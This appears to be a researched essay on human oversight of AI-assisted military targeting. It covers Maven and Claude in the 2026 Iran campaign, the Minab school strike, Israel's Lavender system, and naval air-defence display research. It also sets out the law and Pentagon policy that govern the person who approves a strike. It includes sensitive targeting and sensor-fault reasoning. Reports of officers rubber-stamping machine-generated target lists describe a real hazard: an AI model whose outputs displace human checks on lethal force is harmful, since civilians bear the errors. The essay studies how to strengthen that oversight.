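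None of these figures describes the software in use in 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, states that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has run Maven's image analysis since December 2022. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) summarises an official evaluation from February, which found significant progress in fielding the software but no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. The summary gives no error rates, and the DoD Office of Inspector General lists the full report as classified, with no redacted version.

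### From a box to a point on a map

A weapon needs coordinates, so the computer has to convert the box into a place on the ground. For drone video, it takes the camera's position and direction, extends a line through the middle of the box, and calculates where that line meets a stored model of the terrain. If the camera is at distance *R* and looks down at an angle *φ*, a small pointing error *δ* in radians moves the point along the ground by about

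$$\frac{R\,\delta}{\sin\varphi}$$

For a drone 10 kilometres away looking down at 30 degrees, an error of a tenth of a degree in that angle shifts the marked point by 35 metres. A 20-metre height error in the terrain model has the same effect. In a town, that can be the distance between neighbouring buildings, so a correct label can end up on the wrong house.

Once the computer has stored the point, the rest of the process can run without the picture. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, wanted users to be able to click a white dot to take its coordinate and target it, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment. Manson told Democracy Now! that the dots on the resulting map carry the elevation, the coordinate, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. These dots are similar to radar symbols with text tags.

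Operators can also receive a point without the image it was based on. In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day. Kraus writes that these packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. He doesn't mention an image, so a Ukrainian officer who wanted to check the object may have had to send his own drone.

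A target list also mixes points from different sources. One may come from a box drawn an hour ago and another from a database entry an analyst typed years earlier. The approver can't tell which is which unless the display shows each point's source and date.

### What users of the Maven Smart System see and approve

American commands now view these detections on the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by the data company Palantir. CSIS describes it from public demonstrations and unpublished company documents. The system combines many sources on one map (179 at US Central Command in 2024), including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Networks mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of earlier reporting, adds that no-strike zones appear in blue.

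A user can confirm or correct the labels. In the demonstrations, a user can also select a detected object, compare by time, distance and fuel the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, order the strike, and watch the result, all in the same program. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

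The old arrangement was slow, but each transfer gave someone a reason to look at the detection again. Manson told Hendrix that people had been present at six points in the Army's decision cycle. She reported in 2023 and 2024 that computers were replacing them at three of these points, and that at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

A click approves different things at different stages. An operator who accepts the label "lorry" confirms only that they think the box contains a lorry. Whoever nominates the lorry as a target believes it belongs to the enemy, and whoever orders the strike also accepts the risk to people nearby. If an officer at the last stage sees that a colleague has "validated" the detection, he may think the colleague checked whose lorry it was.

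One officer told Manson that he had rapidly agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Automation bias is a real possibility, but a trained person can recognise a tank in a clear picture in about a second. Judging what a building is used for would take far longer.

### When opening the picture is not enough

The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide. A car covers about 15 by 6 of them, and a standing person seen from above covers one or two. An analyst can confirm from such an image that there is a car, but cannot see who is in it. Drone video is sharper and shows movement, but it doesn't show which side a person is on.

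In October 2019, American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, in which two men died and the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

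On the published facts, the classifier correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat is right, people made the mistake during a raid, when they judged that the vehicle was a threat. Without the detection, they might not have considered the vehicle at all. Better detection can therefore lead people to make more judgements that they can't settle from the image.

People also make such mistakes without a classifier. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts had followed a car on video for about eight hours. Maven played no part in the strike. A member of the Maven team later argued that AI on the drone feeds would have saved the civilians. It might have if it had detected the children near the car, but correct labels for the car and the containers in it would not have shown that the containers held water.

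In an analysis of early strikes in Somalia, Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. This is weak evidence that Maven caused harm, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 1,000 of them were hit in the first 24 hours. Senior officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons.

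Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for the system. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The two descriptions may partly concern the same work, since a ranked point of interest is close to being a target. A language model that summarises thousands of detections also adds a step between the officer and the images.

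Nobody has published how long officers spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day comes to one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel. Ten people on 12-hour shifts would have about 7 minutes per target, and 50 people would have 36. Planners had also prepared some of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). This is an expert's judgement, and it may well be right. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

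### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children.

The New York Times reported in March that, according to the military's preliminary findings, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building, once part of a naval base next door, as a military target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, likewise attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

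Satellite images reviewed by the newspaper were clear enough to show that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. They also showed that the watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Officers are supposed to check the agency's data against newer imagery when the data are old. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

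The documented errors are an outdated database label for the school and a missed human check. American forces made the same kind of mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade using old maps and faulty CIA data. No published evidence shows that an image classifier mislabelled the school or even examined it.

The software's role in the failure is harder to establish. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and O'Connor mentions later press reports of over-reliance on AI. These accounts can all be true. The software may have handled the old label as designed and still made people less likely to question it, because an old entry looks current in a newly ranked list.

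To settle this, investigators would need system logs that record who opened an image of the building, when the image was taken, and whether the screen showed the age of the label. Members of Congress say that an initial report was ready in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November 2026.

### Lavender and labels that no picture can confirm

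In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score came from patterns in data, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect, and at its peak the list of suspects had about 37,000 names.

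An approver can compare a vehicle's label with the picture, but a photograph or drone video of a man at home can't show whether he belongs to an armed group. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was male, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This check could catch a woman on the list but would pass every man Lavender had marked by mistake.

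The officers also described a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, which found about 90% of them correct. The other 10% must be the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, or about 3,700 of 37,000 if the sample was representative. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls this 10% a "false positive rate", but that would mean that Lavender marked a tenth of all non-militants. Gaza had roughly half a million adult men, so this would have produced about 50,000 wrong names, more than the whole list.

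Even that figure depends on what counted as correct. One officer said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Others said a marked phone might have passed to a relative or a stranger. In that case, the score could be right for the phone's former owner, but the attack could kill someone else because the data on who held the phone was outdated.

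The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A few days later, The Guardian reported on a recorded talk from 2023 in which the head of AI at Israel's signals-intelligence unit described a tool that started from known Hamas members and searched for similar people. He said the unit had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the decisions. The talk makes Abraham's account of the method more credible, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked names after October 2023. When Human Rights Watch examined the system in September 2024, it relied largely on published accounts.

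## Displays and procedures that let operators check

A display cannot show evidence that nobody has collected, such as which side a man in a photograph is on. Often the evidence exists, but the operator has to select a track, open a window or ask a colleague to get it. Since 1988, researchers have tested several ways to make such evidence easier to get. Most measured how fast people found information, but far fewer measured whether people then rejected more wrong labels.

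### Pictures and raw video on request

An operator who opens the picture can catch a label that is visibly wrong, such as a rock marked as a vehicle. In 1997, the US Air Force tried this on JSTARS, an aircraft that watches the ground by radar. Software marked possible missile launchers on a detailed radar image and added labels such as "TEL UP", for a launcher with its missile raised. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues collected questionnaires from four operators (*A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense*, 1998).

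All four found the images and marks useful, but three wanted them built into the normal JSTARS display instead of in a separate program. One reported losing track of the wider situation because the normal display was hard to reach from the new one, and warned that the work would otherwise become "one person's only task". Two said the new interface somewhat increased their workload.

Riegler and colleagues did not measure whether anyone identified a launcher correctly, and some of the answers concerned laboratory demonstrations instead of flights. The study therefore shows only what four people preferred. Their preference is weak evidence, because cues made volunteers more confident but not more accurate in the experiment by See and colleagues. The Apache pilots, who usually had minutes to look, are still better evidence for imagery.

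On a radar console, a button could show the raw video under the symbols for a few seconds. An operator might then notice two echoes under one symbol, or none at all. Showing the video only on request would keep the screen uncluttered.

### Climb and descent on the main screen

Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. On *Vincennes*, that display would have contradicted the false report that the aircraft was descending. Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, in *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control*, described Navy displays on which officers still had to select a track to read its altitude and watch the number change. They warned that someone who can't easily see the altitude may assume one that fits the situation, and may keep believing it even after seeing the real figure.

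One proposed display was a 3-D view with miniature aircraft that tilted up or down. Baumann and colleagues found in 1997 that people located descending aircraft faster in such a view than on a flat map. But the flat map showed the climb rate only after the user selected a track, so the two displays differed in more than the number of dimensions.

Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001), in *Searching for Tracks Imaged as Symbols or Realistic Icons*, separated the effect of the view from the effects of what information it gave and how. In the study, 32 students searched a screen of 48 tracks for six that matched a description, such as descending aircraft. Having to move the cursor over each track to see its altitude or climb added 11.6 seconds per search. Showing these as numbers instead of lines and arrows added 2.4 seconds. When both views gave the same information in the same way, searches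 were 4.4 seconds faster on the flat map with symbols than in the 3-D view with icons.

The 3-D view had done better earlier because it showed the climb directly, and a small arrow on a flat map can do that too. *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* reached a similar conclusion. In that study, situation awareness with the 3-D display started at a third of its level with flat symbols and took four minutes to catch up.

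A display of realistic icons meant to prevent mistakes about altitude could also cause mistakes about heading. In a separate experiment with another 32 students, Smallman and colleagues found that people searching for a given heading made errors over 36% of the time with icons in the 3-D view, compared with about 2% in the other conditions. Seen at an angle, an aircraft flying level to the northeast looks like one climbing to the east.

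An arrow showing climb or descent takes up almost no space, but it isn't reliable until the radar has measured enough heights. With the measurement error used earlier, two radar heights taken eight seconds apart leave the climb rate uncertain by about 4,500 feet per minute. Fitting a straight line to eight heights over 56 seconds reduces the uncertainty to about 500 feet per minute, which is low enough to tell an ordinary climb from a descent. The display should leave the arrow off until then. If the aircraft's transponder replies, the display can use its altitude reports to show the arrow much sooner.

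The *Vincennes* crew had the correct altitude on their read-outs and did not use it, so some people would probably overlook an arrow too. But everyone in front of the large screen, including the captain and his advisers, could see the arrow without selecting anything, and any of them could object.

### How much a symbol should tell

The half diamond does not show an aircraft's type. A revised American military standard, MIL-STD-2525B, puts a letter or small picture inside the frame, such as "F" for a fighter. In *Building Situation Awareness*, Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues compared a coloured version of the older symbols with a modified version of the MIL-STD-2525B symbols and with 3-D icons. Their 45 participants, most of them on active duty in the Navy, worked with a frozen picture of 296 tracks and map points in the Arabian Gulf. The table gives average times in seconds.

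| Task | Older naval symbols | Revised symbols | 3-D icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the airliners over water below 25,000 feet | 106.7 | 91.5 | 80.0 |
| Find the friendly aircraft with no encrypted IFF reply | 39.8 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Find the neutral tankers | 86.0 | 35.1 | 93.1 |
| Count the suspected fighters | 29.7 | 17.3 | 25.1 |

The revised symbols saved 51 seconds in the tanker task because participants could read a ship's type from its symbol. With the other two sets, they had to open a text read-out for each neutral ship. The differences in the altitude task could be due to chance, although with only nine people using the icons, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. In the fighter task, three of those nine mistook a reconnaissance plane for a fighter with the same airframe.

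The IFF task is the most relevant to oversight. No symbol showed whether an aircraft had answered the IFF query, so people needed about 40 seconds to find the three silent aircraft among only 12. A small "no reply" mark on the symbols of silent aircraft would probably shorten this search as much as the type letters shortened the search for tankers.

McFadden, Jeon and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of symbol sets for naval tactical displays*, found no advantage for the revised symbols over well-designed older ones when both were in colour. Their Canadian study tested how easily people could find the basic shapes, so the result is compatible with that of Winters and colleagues, whose American study found gains from the extra information inside the shapes. McFadden and colleagues also advised using only a few very distinct icons at a time, because people recognised complex or similar ones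 less well.

The US Navy also tried a hybrid called the *Symbicon*, which puts the letter from the military symbol inside the outline of a ship or aircraft that turns to show its heading. In *Symbicons*, Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001) had 36 students name single marks as fast as they could. The students named the type of platform 405 milliseconds faster with Symbicons, and 394 milliseconds faster with ordinary military symbols, than with 3-D icons. Accuracy was about 12% higher with either than with 3-D icons. The hybrid was no real improvement on the ordinary symbol, and the researchers concede that their data do not make a "compelling case" for it.

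Adding information that the task requires tends to help more than redrawing the symbol. Miller (1993), in *User Interface Design and Evaluation of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare Console*, tested changes to a display that showed only the direction of radar signals. Adding the distance to each source improved a combined score of speed, errors and workload by 60%. Colour improved it by 17% and new icons by 15%.

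Winters and colleagues asked participants in their experiment to find and read the labels, but not to judge whether any were wrong. The times therefore measure only how quickly people can take in what the computer or a colleague has concluded. On *Vincennes*, an "F" inside the symbol would have spread the mistaken F-14 identification faster. A display that shows a type letter should also show whether a sensor measured the type or a person entered it.

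### The Navy's research after Vincennes

The US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the *Vincennes* shootdown. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that experienced officers running demanding scenarios on existing equipment confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, mixed up climbing and descending aircraft, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Other officers were evidently prone to the same kinds of mistakes as the *Vincennes* crew.

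The team built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who advises on weapons. An arrow next to the altitude showed climb or descent, and a plot showed the selected aircraft's past height and distance. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was unknown, and what the officers had to assume to accept it. For instance, to regard an aircraft as a threat, they might have to assume it was carrying a weapon.

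Eight expert teams each ran two crowded scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more critical contacts early, sent fewer messages to clarify the situation and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the display about two thirds of the time.

These results are good for awareness, but they don't include the number of mistaken attacks. A display that prompts crews to act sooner could save a ship from a missile and still endanger an airliner. Morrison and colleagues also lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the list of evidence may have contributed little to the gains. Officers disliked one panel, which compared a track with templates of known threats, and the team dropped it from the next version.

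### When reasons and percentages mislead

A list of evidence is a form of explanation, and explanations can increase trust in a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2021 with people who judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions, advised by an AI about as accurate as they were. When its answers came with explanations, people accepted them more often, right or wrong, and did no better overall than with a confidence value alone.

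Later work has found conditions in which explanations help. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's advice. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. But in 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI and found no significant overall benefit from explanations or confidence values.

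An air-defence display is more useful when it gives reasons that an officer can test. "Fast, silent and closing" only repeats the case for the label. From "No reply to three IFF queries, receiver last tested at 14:10", the officer can see that the receiver might be broken and ask whether it is working.

Confidence values are meant to distinguish weak labels from strong ones, which otherwise look the same. Three of the four JSTARS operators asked for one beside each label, and one wanted a figure as simple as 60, 70 or 80%. The trial system did show a probability, but in a separate window. Three operators rated that window's effect on workload at 2.3 on average, where 3 meant no change and lower numbers meant more work. Operators evidently wanted the figure without the extra step of consulting another window.

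A confidence value that updates can help operators if it tracks the system's actual accuracy. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots in a simulator handled icing better when a decision aid kept updating its confidence. But classifier scores are often poorly calibrated, so a safer display would give a record, such as "labels like this were right 12 times out of 20 in exercises". With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and the display should show that range too.

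### Where an identity came from and how old it is

A label's source and age can expose two errors that the symbol hides: an old identity on a track that has since crossed another, and a single report that several ships have copied. Showing them adds a few characters to the read-out. On *Vincennes*, a tag such as "F-14: one Mode 2 reply, 3 min ago, manual unit" would have shown the captain how little evidence supported the label.

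The TADMUS team displayed the age of each alert instead of the clock time, because officers cared about how old the alert was. An age display can mislead if the computer resets it whenever a ship retransmits the label. The count must start at the original evidence, and the data link must carry the name of the ship that first assigned the identity along with the label. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors these measures would catch.

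A warning that an identification sensor has failed matters even more, because the fault affects many tracks at once. The new watch on *Gettysburg* did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. A computer could test the equipment continuously by interrogating aircraft that the crew knows from other evidence to be friendly.

Suppose it queries ten such aircraft every ten minutes. As before, 5% fail to answer when the equipment works, and a fault loses half of all replies. The designer has to decide how many silent aircraft should trigger the warning.

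| Silent aircraft needed for a warning | Chance of detecting the fault in one test | False warnings if the equipment works |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 96% | About 1.7 a day |
| 4 of 10 | 87% | About 1 a week |

Crews would soon ignore a warning that is false more than once a day, so four is probably the better choice. If the computer misses the fault in one test, it will usually find it ten minutes later. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but an aircraft with a broken transponder would fail every time, so the computer should exclude that aircraft after a few tests and notify the crew.

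### A second source and a second opinion

Some errors remain however good the display is, because the operator has no evidence that could contradict them. In those cases, a rule can require a second source of evidence before an attack. In the earlier example, the computer labelled 59 of 1,000 tracks hostile, and on average 49.5 of those were harmless. Suppose an independent test confirms 80% of hostile objects but also 10% of harmless ones. Requiring both the hostile label and the test's confirmation would reduce the number of harmless objects attacked from 49.5 to about 5, but increase the number of hostile objects missed from 0.5 to 2.4.

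Whether that is worth it depends on the weapon and the traffic, as with any choice between holding fire and firing. The rule also can't count a ship as a second source if it only received the same label over the data link. Someone has to decide beforehand what happens when the second source doesn't respond in time.

A simpler procedure is to assign one person to argue that the target is harmless and to require the captain to answer before firing. The argument can be one sentence, taking perhaps ten seconds, that gives the most likely harmless explanation and one observation that would support it. This procedure addresses what happened on *Vincennes*, where an officer said "possible COMAIR" and the label did not change.

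Evidence for assigning a crew member to object is mixed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that groups produced more and better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. A crew may also stop listening to someone who objects to everything. Rotating the job and giving that person a different source, such as the flight schedule or the radio to the carrier, would make the objection more than a formality. Without separate evidence, a second person is likely to repeat the first one's mistake, as the two-person crews in Skitka's experiments did.

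### Training with planted errors

Crews rarely see the computer fail, so instructors can add wrong labels to exercises. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a similar approach in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail on rare occasions during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced insufficient checking but did not eliminate it, and the task had little in common with air defence.

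Instructors need to score correct labels as well as wrong ones, because a crew that has only become more suspicious will also catch more wrong labels. Suppose a crew rejects 10% of wrong labels and 2% of correct ones before training, and 50% of wrong labels and 20% of correct ones afterwards. If 2% of the computer's labels are wrong in service, the crew's overall error rate has risen from under 4% to about 21%. Its sensitivity (*d′*), a measure of how well it distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones, is still about 0.8.

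To avoid this, the planted errors should be ones that a crew could detect from the information available in service. For example, an aircraft could be labelled hostile even though its recorded height and route fit a scheduled flight. Some errors should also label enemy aircraft as neutral. Instructors should keep all planted errors off systems with live weapons, because a false missile track could cause the accident that the exercise is meant to prevent.

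The main drawback is the crew time required. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith put the full set of TADMUS training methods at about 12.5 hours. For their final experiment, they cut it to 5.5 hours of lessons, practice scenarios and structured debriefings. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both this training and the new display with eight teams that had neither. The paper doesn't report results, and the comparison could not have separated the effect of the training from that of the display.

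### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a frigate is tracking an aircraft 28 nautical miles away and closing at 6 miles a minute. The last safe firing point is 10 miles, and launching takes 15 seconds, so the crew has 165 seconds to check. On an older display, the captain would see a half diamond pointing at his ship. A redesigned display would keep the main screen simple, with a dashed outline for an identity that no sensor has confirmed, a downward arrow, and a mark for no IFF reply. Selecting the track would open the following panel.

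| Item | What the panel shows |
|---|---|
| Identity | Assumed hostile, by rule, because it took off from a hostile country |
| Source and age | Assigned by another ship 6 minutes ago, no new evidence since |
| Height | 14,000 feet, falling 1,800 feet a minute, with a plot of the last 3 minutes |
| IFF | No reply in any mode |
| IFF equipment | Fault likely: 5 of 10 known friendly aircraft are silent |
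| Fits an attack | Closing on the ship, descending, silent |
| Fits an airliner | Speed, and a descent that leads to an airport 45 miles ahead |
| Unknown | Type, radar signals |
| Time left to check | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| If nobody decides | The system holds fire |

The officer's first mistake might be to read the descent as a dive at the ship. The height plot makes that less likely because it shows that, at its present rate of descent, the aircraft would pass over the frigate at about 5,600 feet. The aircraft could still be hostile, since an attacker could release a missile from that height or higher.

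The line about the IFF equipment changes the assessment much more. Suppose that 5% of aircraft on such a course are hostile and the rest are airliners, and that 90% of hostile aircraft and 5% of airliners don't answer in the civil mode. If the equipment is working, silence raises the chance that this aircraft is hostile to about 49%. If a fault is losing half of all replies, the chance is only about 9%. The panel doesn't show either percentage because the starting figure of 5% is a guess. Starting from 10% would give 17% instead of 9%.

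After reading for 15 seconds, the officer asks a nearby ship with different IFF software to interrogate the aircraft. The answer takes 40 seconds. If that ship receives a civil code that matches a scheduled flight, the chance that the aircraft is hostile drops below 1%. The officer then changes the identity to neutral, and the panel records the code, the ship that received it and the time.

If the other ship's equipment is working and it gets no reply either, the aircraft is silent, and the chance is back at about 49%. The crew has 110 seconds left. One operator calls the aircraft on the civil distress frequency, giving its position, height and course so that the pilot can tell the call is for him. The officer assigned to argue for a harmless explanation points to the airport and asks its control tower about arrivals. Either call may identify the aircraft, but both may go unanswered. If they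 do, the captain reaches the firing point with a track about as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. He at least knows how uncertain the evidence is, and that the ship will not fire unless he orders it to.

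## What law and military policy require of the person who approves

The captain in the worked example may reach the firing point with a track that is about as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. The law of armed conflict sets no probability above which he may fire. It requires him to look for evidence first and sets a presumption for cases that remain doubtful, but the strictest of these rules protect people and buildings on land.

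### Verification and doubt

The main duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

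An officer who approves a strike from a console clearly decides upon an attack, but it is less clear how far down the ranks the duty reaches. Switzerland ratified the Protocol with a reservation limiting these duties to commanders of battalions and larger units, and withdrew the reservation in 2005. An analyst who only confirms the label "lorry" may fall outside the wording, even if the officer who orders the strike relies on that confirmation.

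Article 49 limits the detailed rules to attacks that may harm civilians on land. When a ship fires at an aircraft in flight, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, described this standard in a 1987 commentary as slightly less demanding. A 2009 manual by experts convened at Harvard removes most of this difference. It calls for all feasible precautions before an attack on an aircraft and lists factors to consider, including IFF codes, altitude, replies to radio calls and air traffic information. The manual is not binding, but by its standard the *Vincennes* crew should have weighed the altitude and the civil code on their read-outs.

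None of these rules protects friendly aircrew. The jets that American forces shot down in 2003 and 2024 were military aircraft, so the duty to spare civilians did not cover them. Only rules of engagement and other military policy required the crews that fired to identify the jets correctly.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and a 2005 ICRC study concluded that it includes the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

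States have disagreed about whether the law requires a presumption of civilian status. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary international law contained such a presumption. In July 2023, it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

### What is feasible when the data are missing

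When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" meant practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. It added that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them. Several other NATO members made similar declarations.

Suppose an officer has 60 seconds to decide, and the data behind a label exist only on another ship. On a narrow reading, the officer breaks no rule by approving the label, because nothing more was feasible. This is fair to the officer, but it would let a military reduce its legal duties by buying displays that show less. On a wider reading, the duty also covers the people who planned the operation and decided how the officer would get information. Compliance then depends on what they could have arranged days or months earlier.

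In 2000, a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor for the former Yugoslavia came close to the wider reading in its review of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. It also called the duty "high but not absolute" and left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which means to use.

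The wider reading also has limits. No rule obliges a state to buy the best sensors. Article 36 requires states to review whether the use of a new weapon would be lawful, but it doesn't prescribe what an operator's screen must show. The wider reading is most convincing when the evidence already exists and a modest change would let the officer see it. The case of the school in Minab looks like a failure on either reading, because clear satellite images of the school existed and an officer usually has time to check such images when the target is a fixed building.

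A display can also remove the doubt on which the presumption depends. In the earlier example, only 16% of the "hostile" labels were right. An officer who knew this would have to doubt every such label, but may not doubt any when the display shows only a row of identical half diamonds. In its *Galić* judgment (2003), the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what it was reasonable to believe given the information available to the attacker. That test protects an airliner better if judges expect officers to know how often their system's labels are wrong.

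Britain also declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only when substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Other states need not share this view, but it shows how much latitude a commander who fears an incoming missile may claim.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

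The clause on system status would arguably cover a warning that the IFF equipment has failed. The interface rules do not require a designer to show the evidence for a label, how old the label is or who assigned it. A display with plain half diamonds and a working status panel could therefore comply.

The directive calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if a person selects the targets, even when the computer finds, identifies and ranks them. A person controls an *operator-supervised* weapon only by veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. They don't depend on what the operator knows, so someone who accepts a label in two seconds selects a target just as much as someone who has studied the picture.

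The classification matters because senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. Approval on *Gettysburg* and veto in Patriot's automatic mode would both be exempt. The general rules on testing, training and interfaces still apply to exempt weapons.

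The directive may not apply at all to software that only proposes targets if that software doesn't count as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring tools like Maven more clearly under the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

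A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have been made public by 4 December.

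In March, Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently" dropped the human-judgement requirement. The memo did not cancel the directive, which the Pentagon still cites, so it may show where policy is heading more than it changes the rules. By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

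NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon told reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That overstates the directive, which allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. American targeting doctrine, revised in April without public notice, has a chapter on future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would move the person from approving attacks to vetoing them, and they may have too little time to do so.

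American allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three standards rely on the word "appropriate", so depending on who interprets it, an officer could meet them by checking carefully or just by clicking quickly.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that attack without anyone having to approve the strike. The talks therefore leave out many of the people who approve a machine's label.

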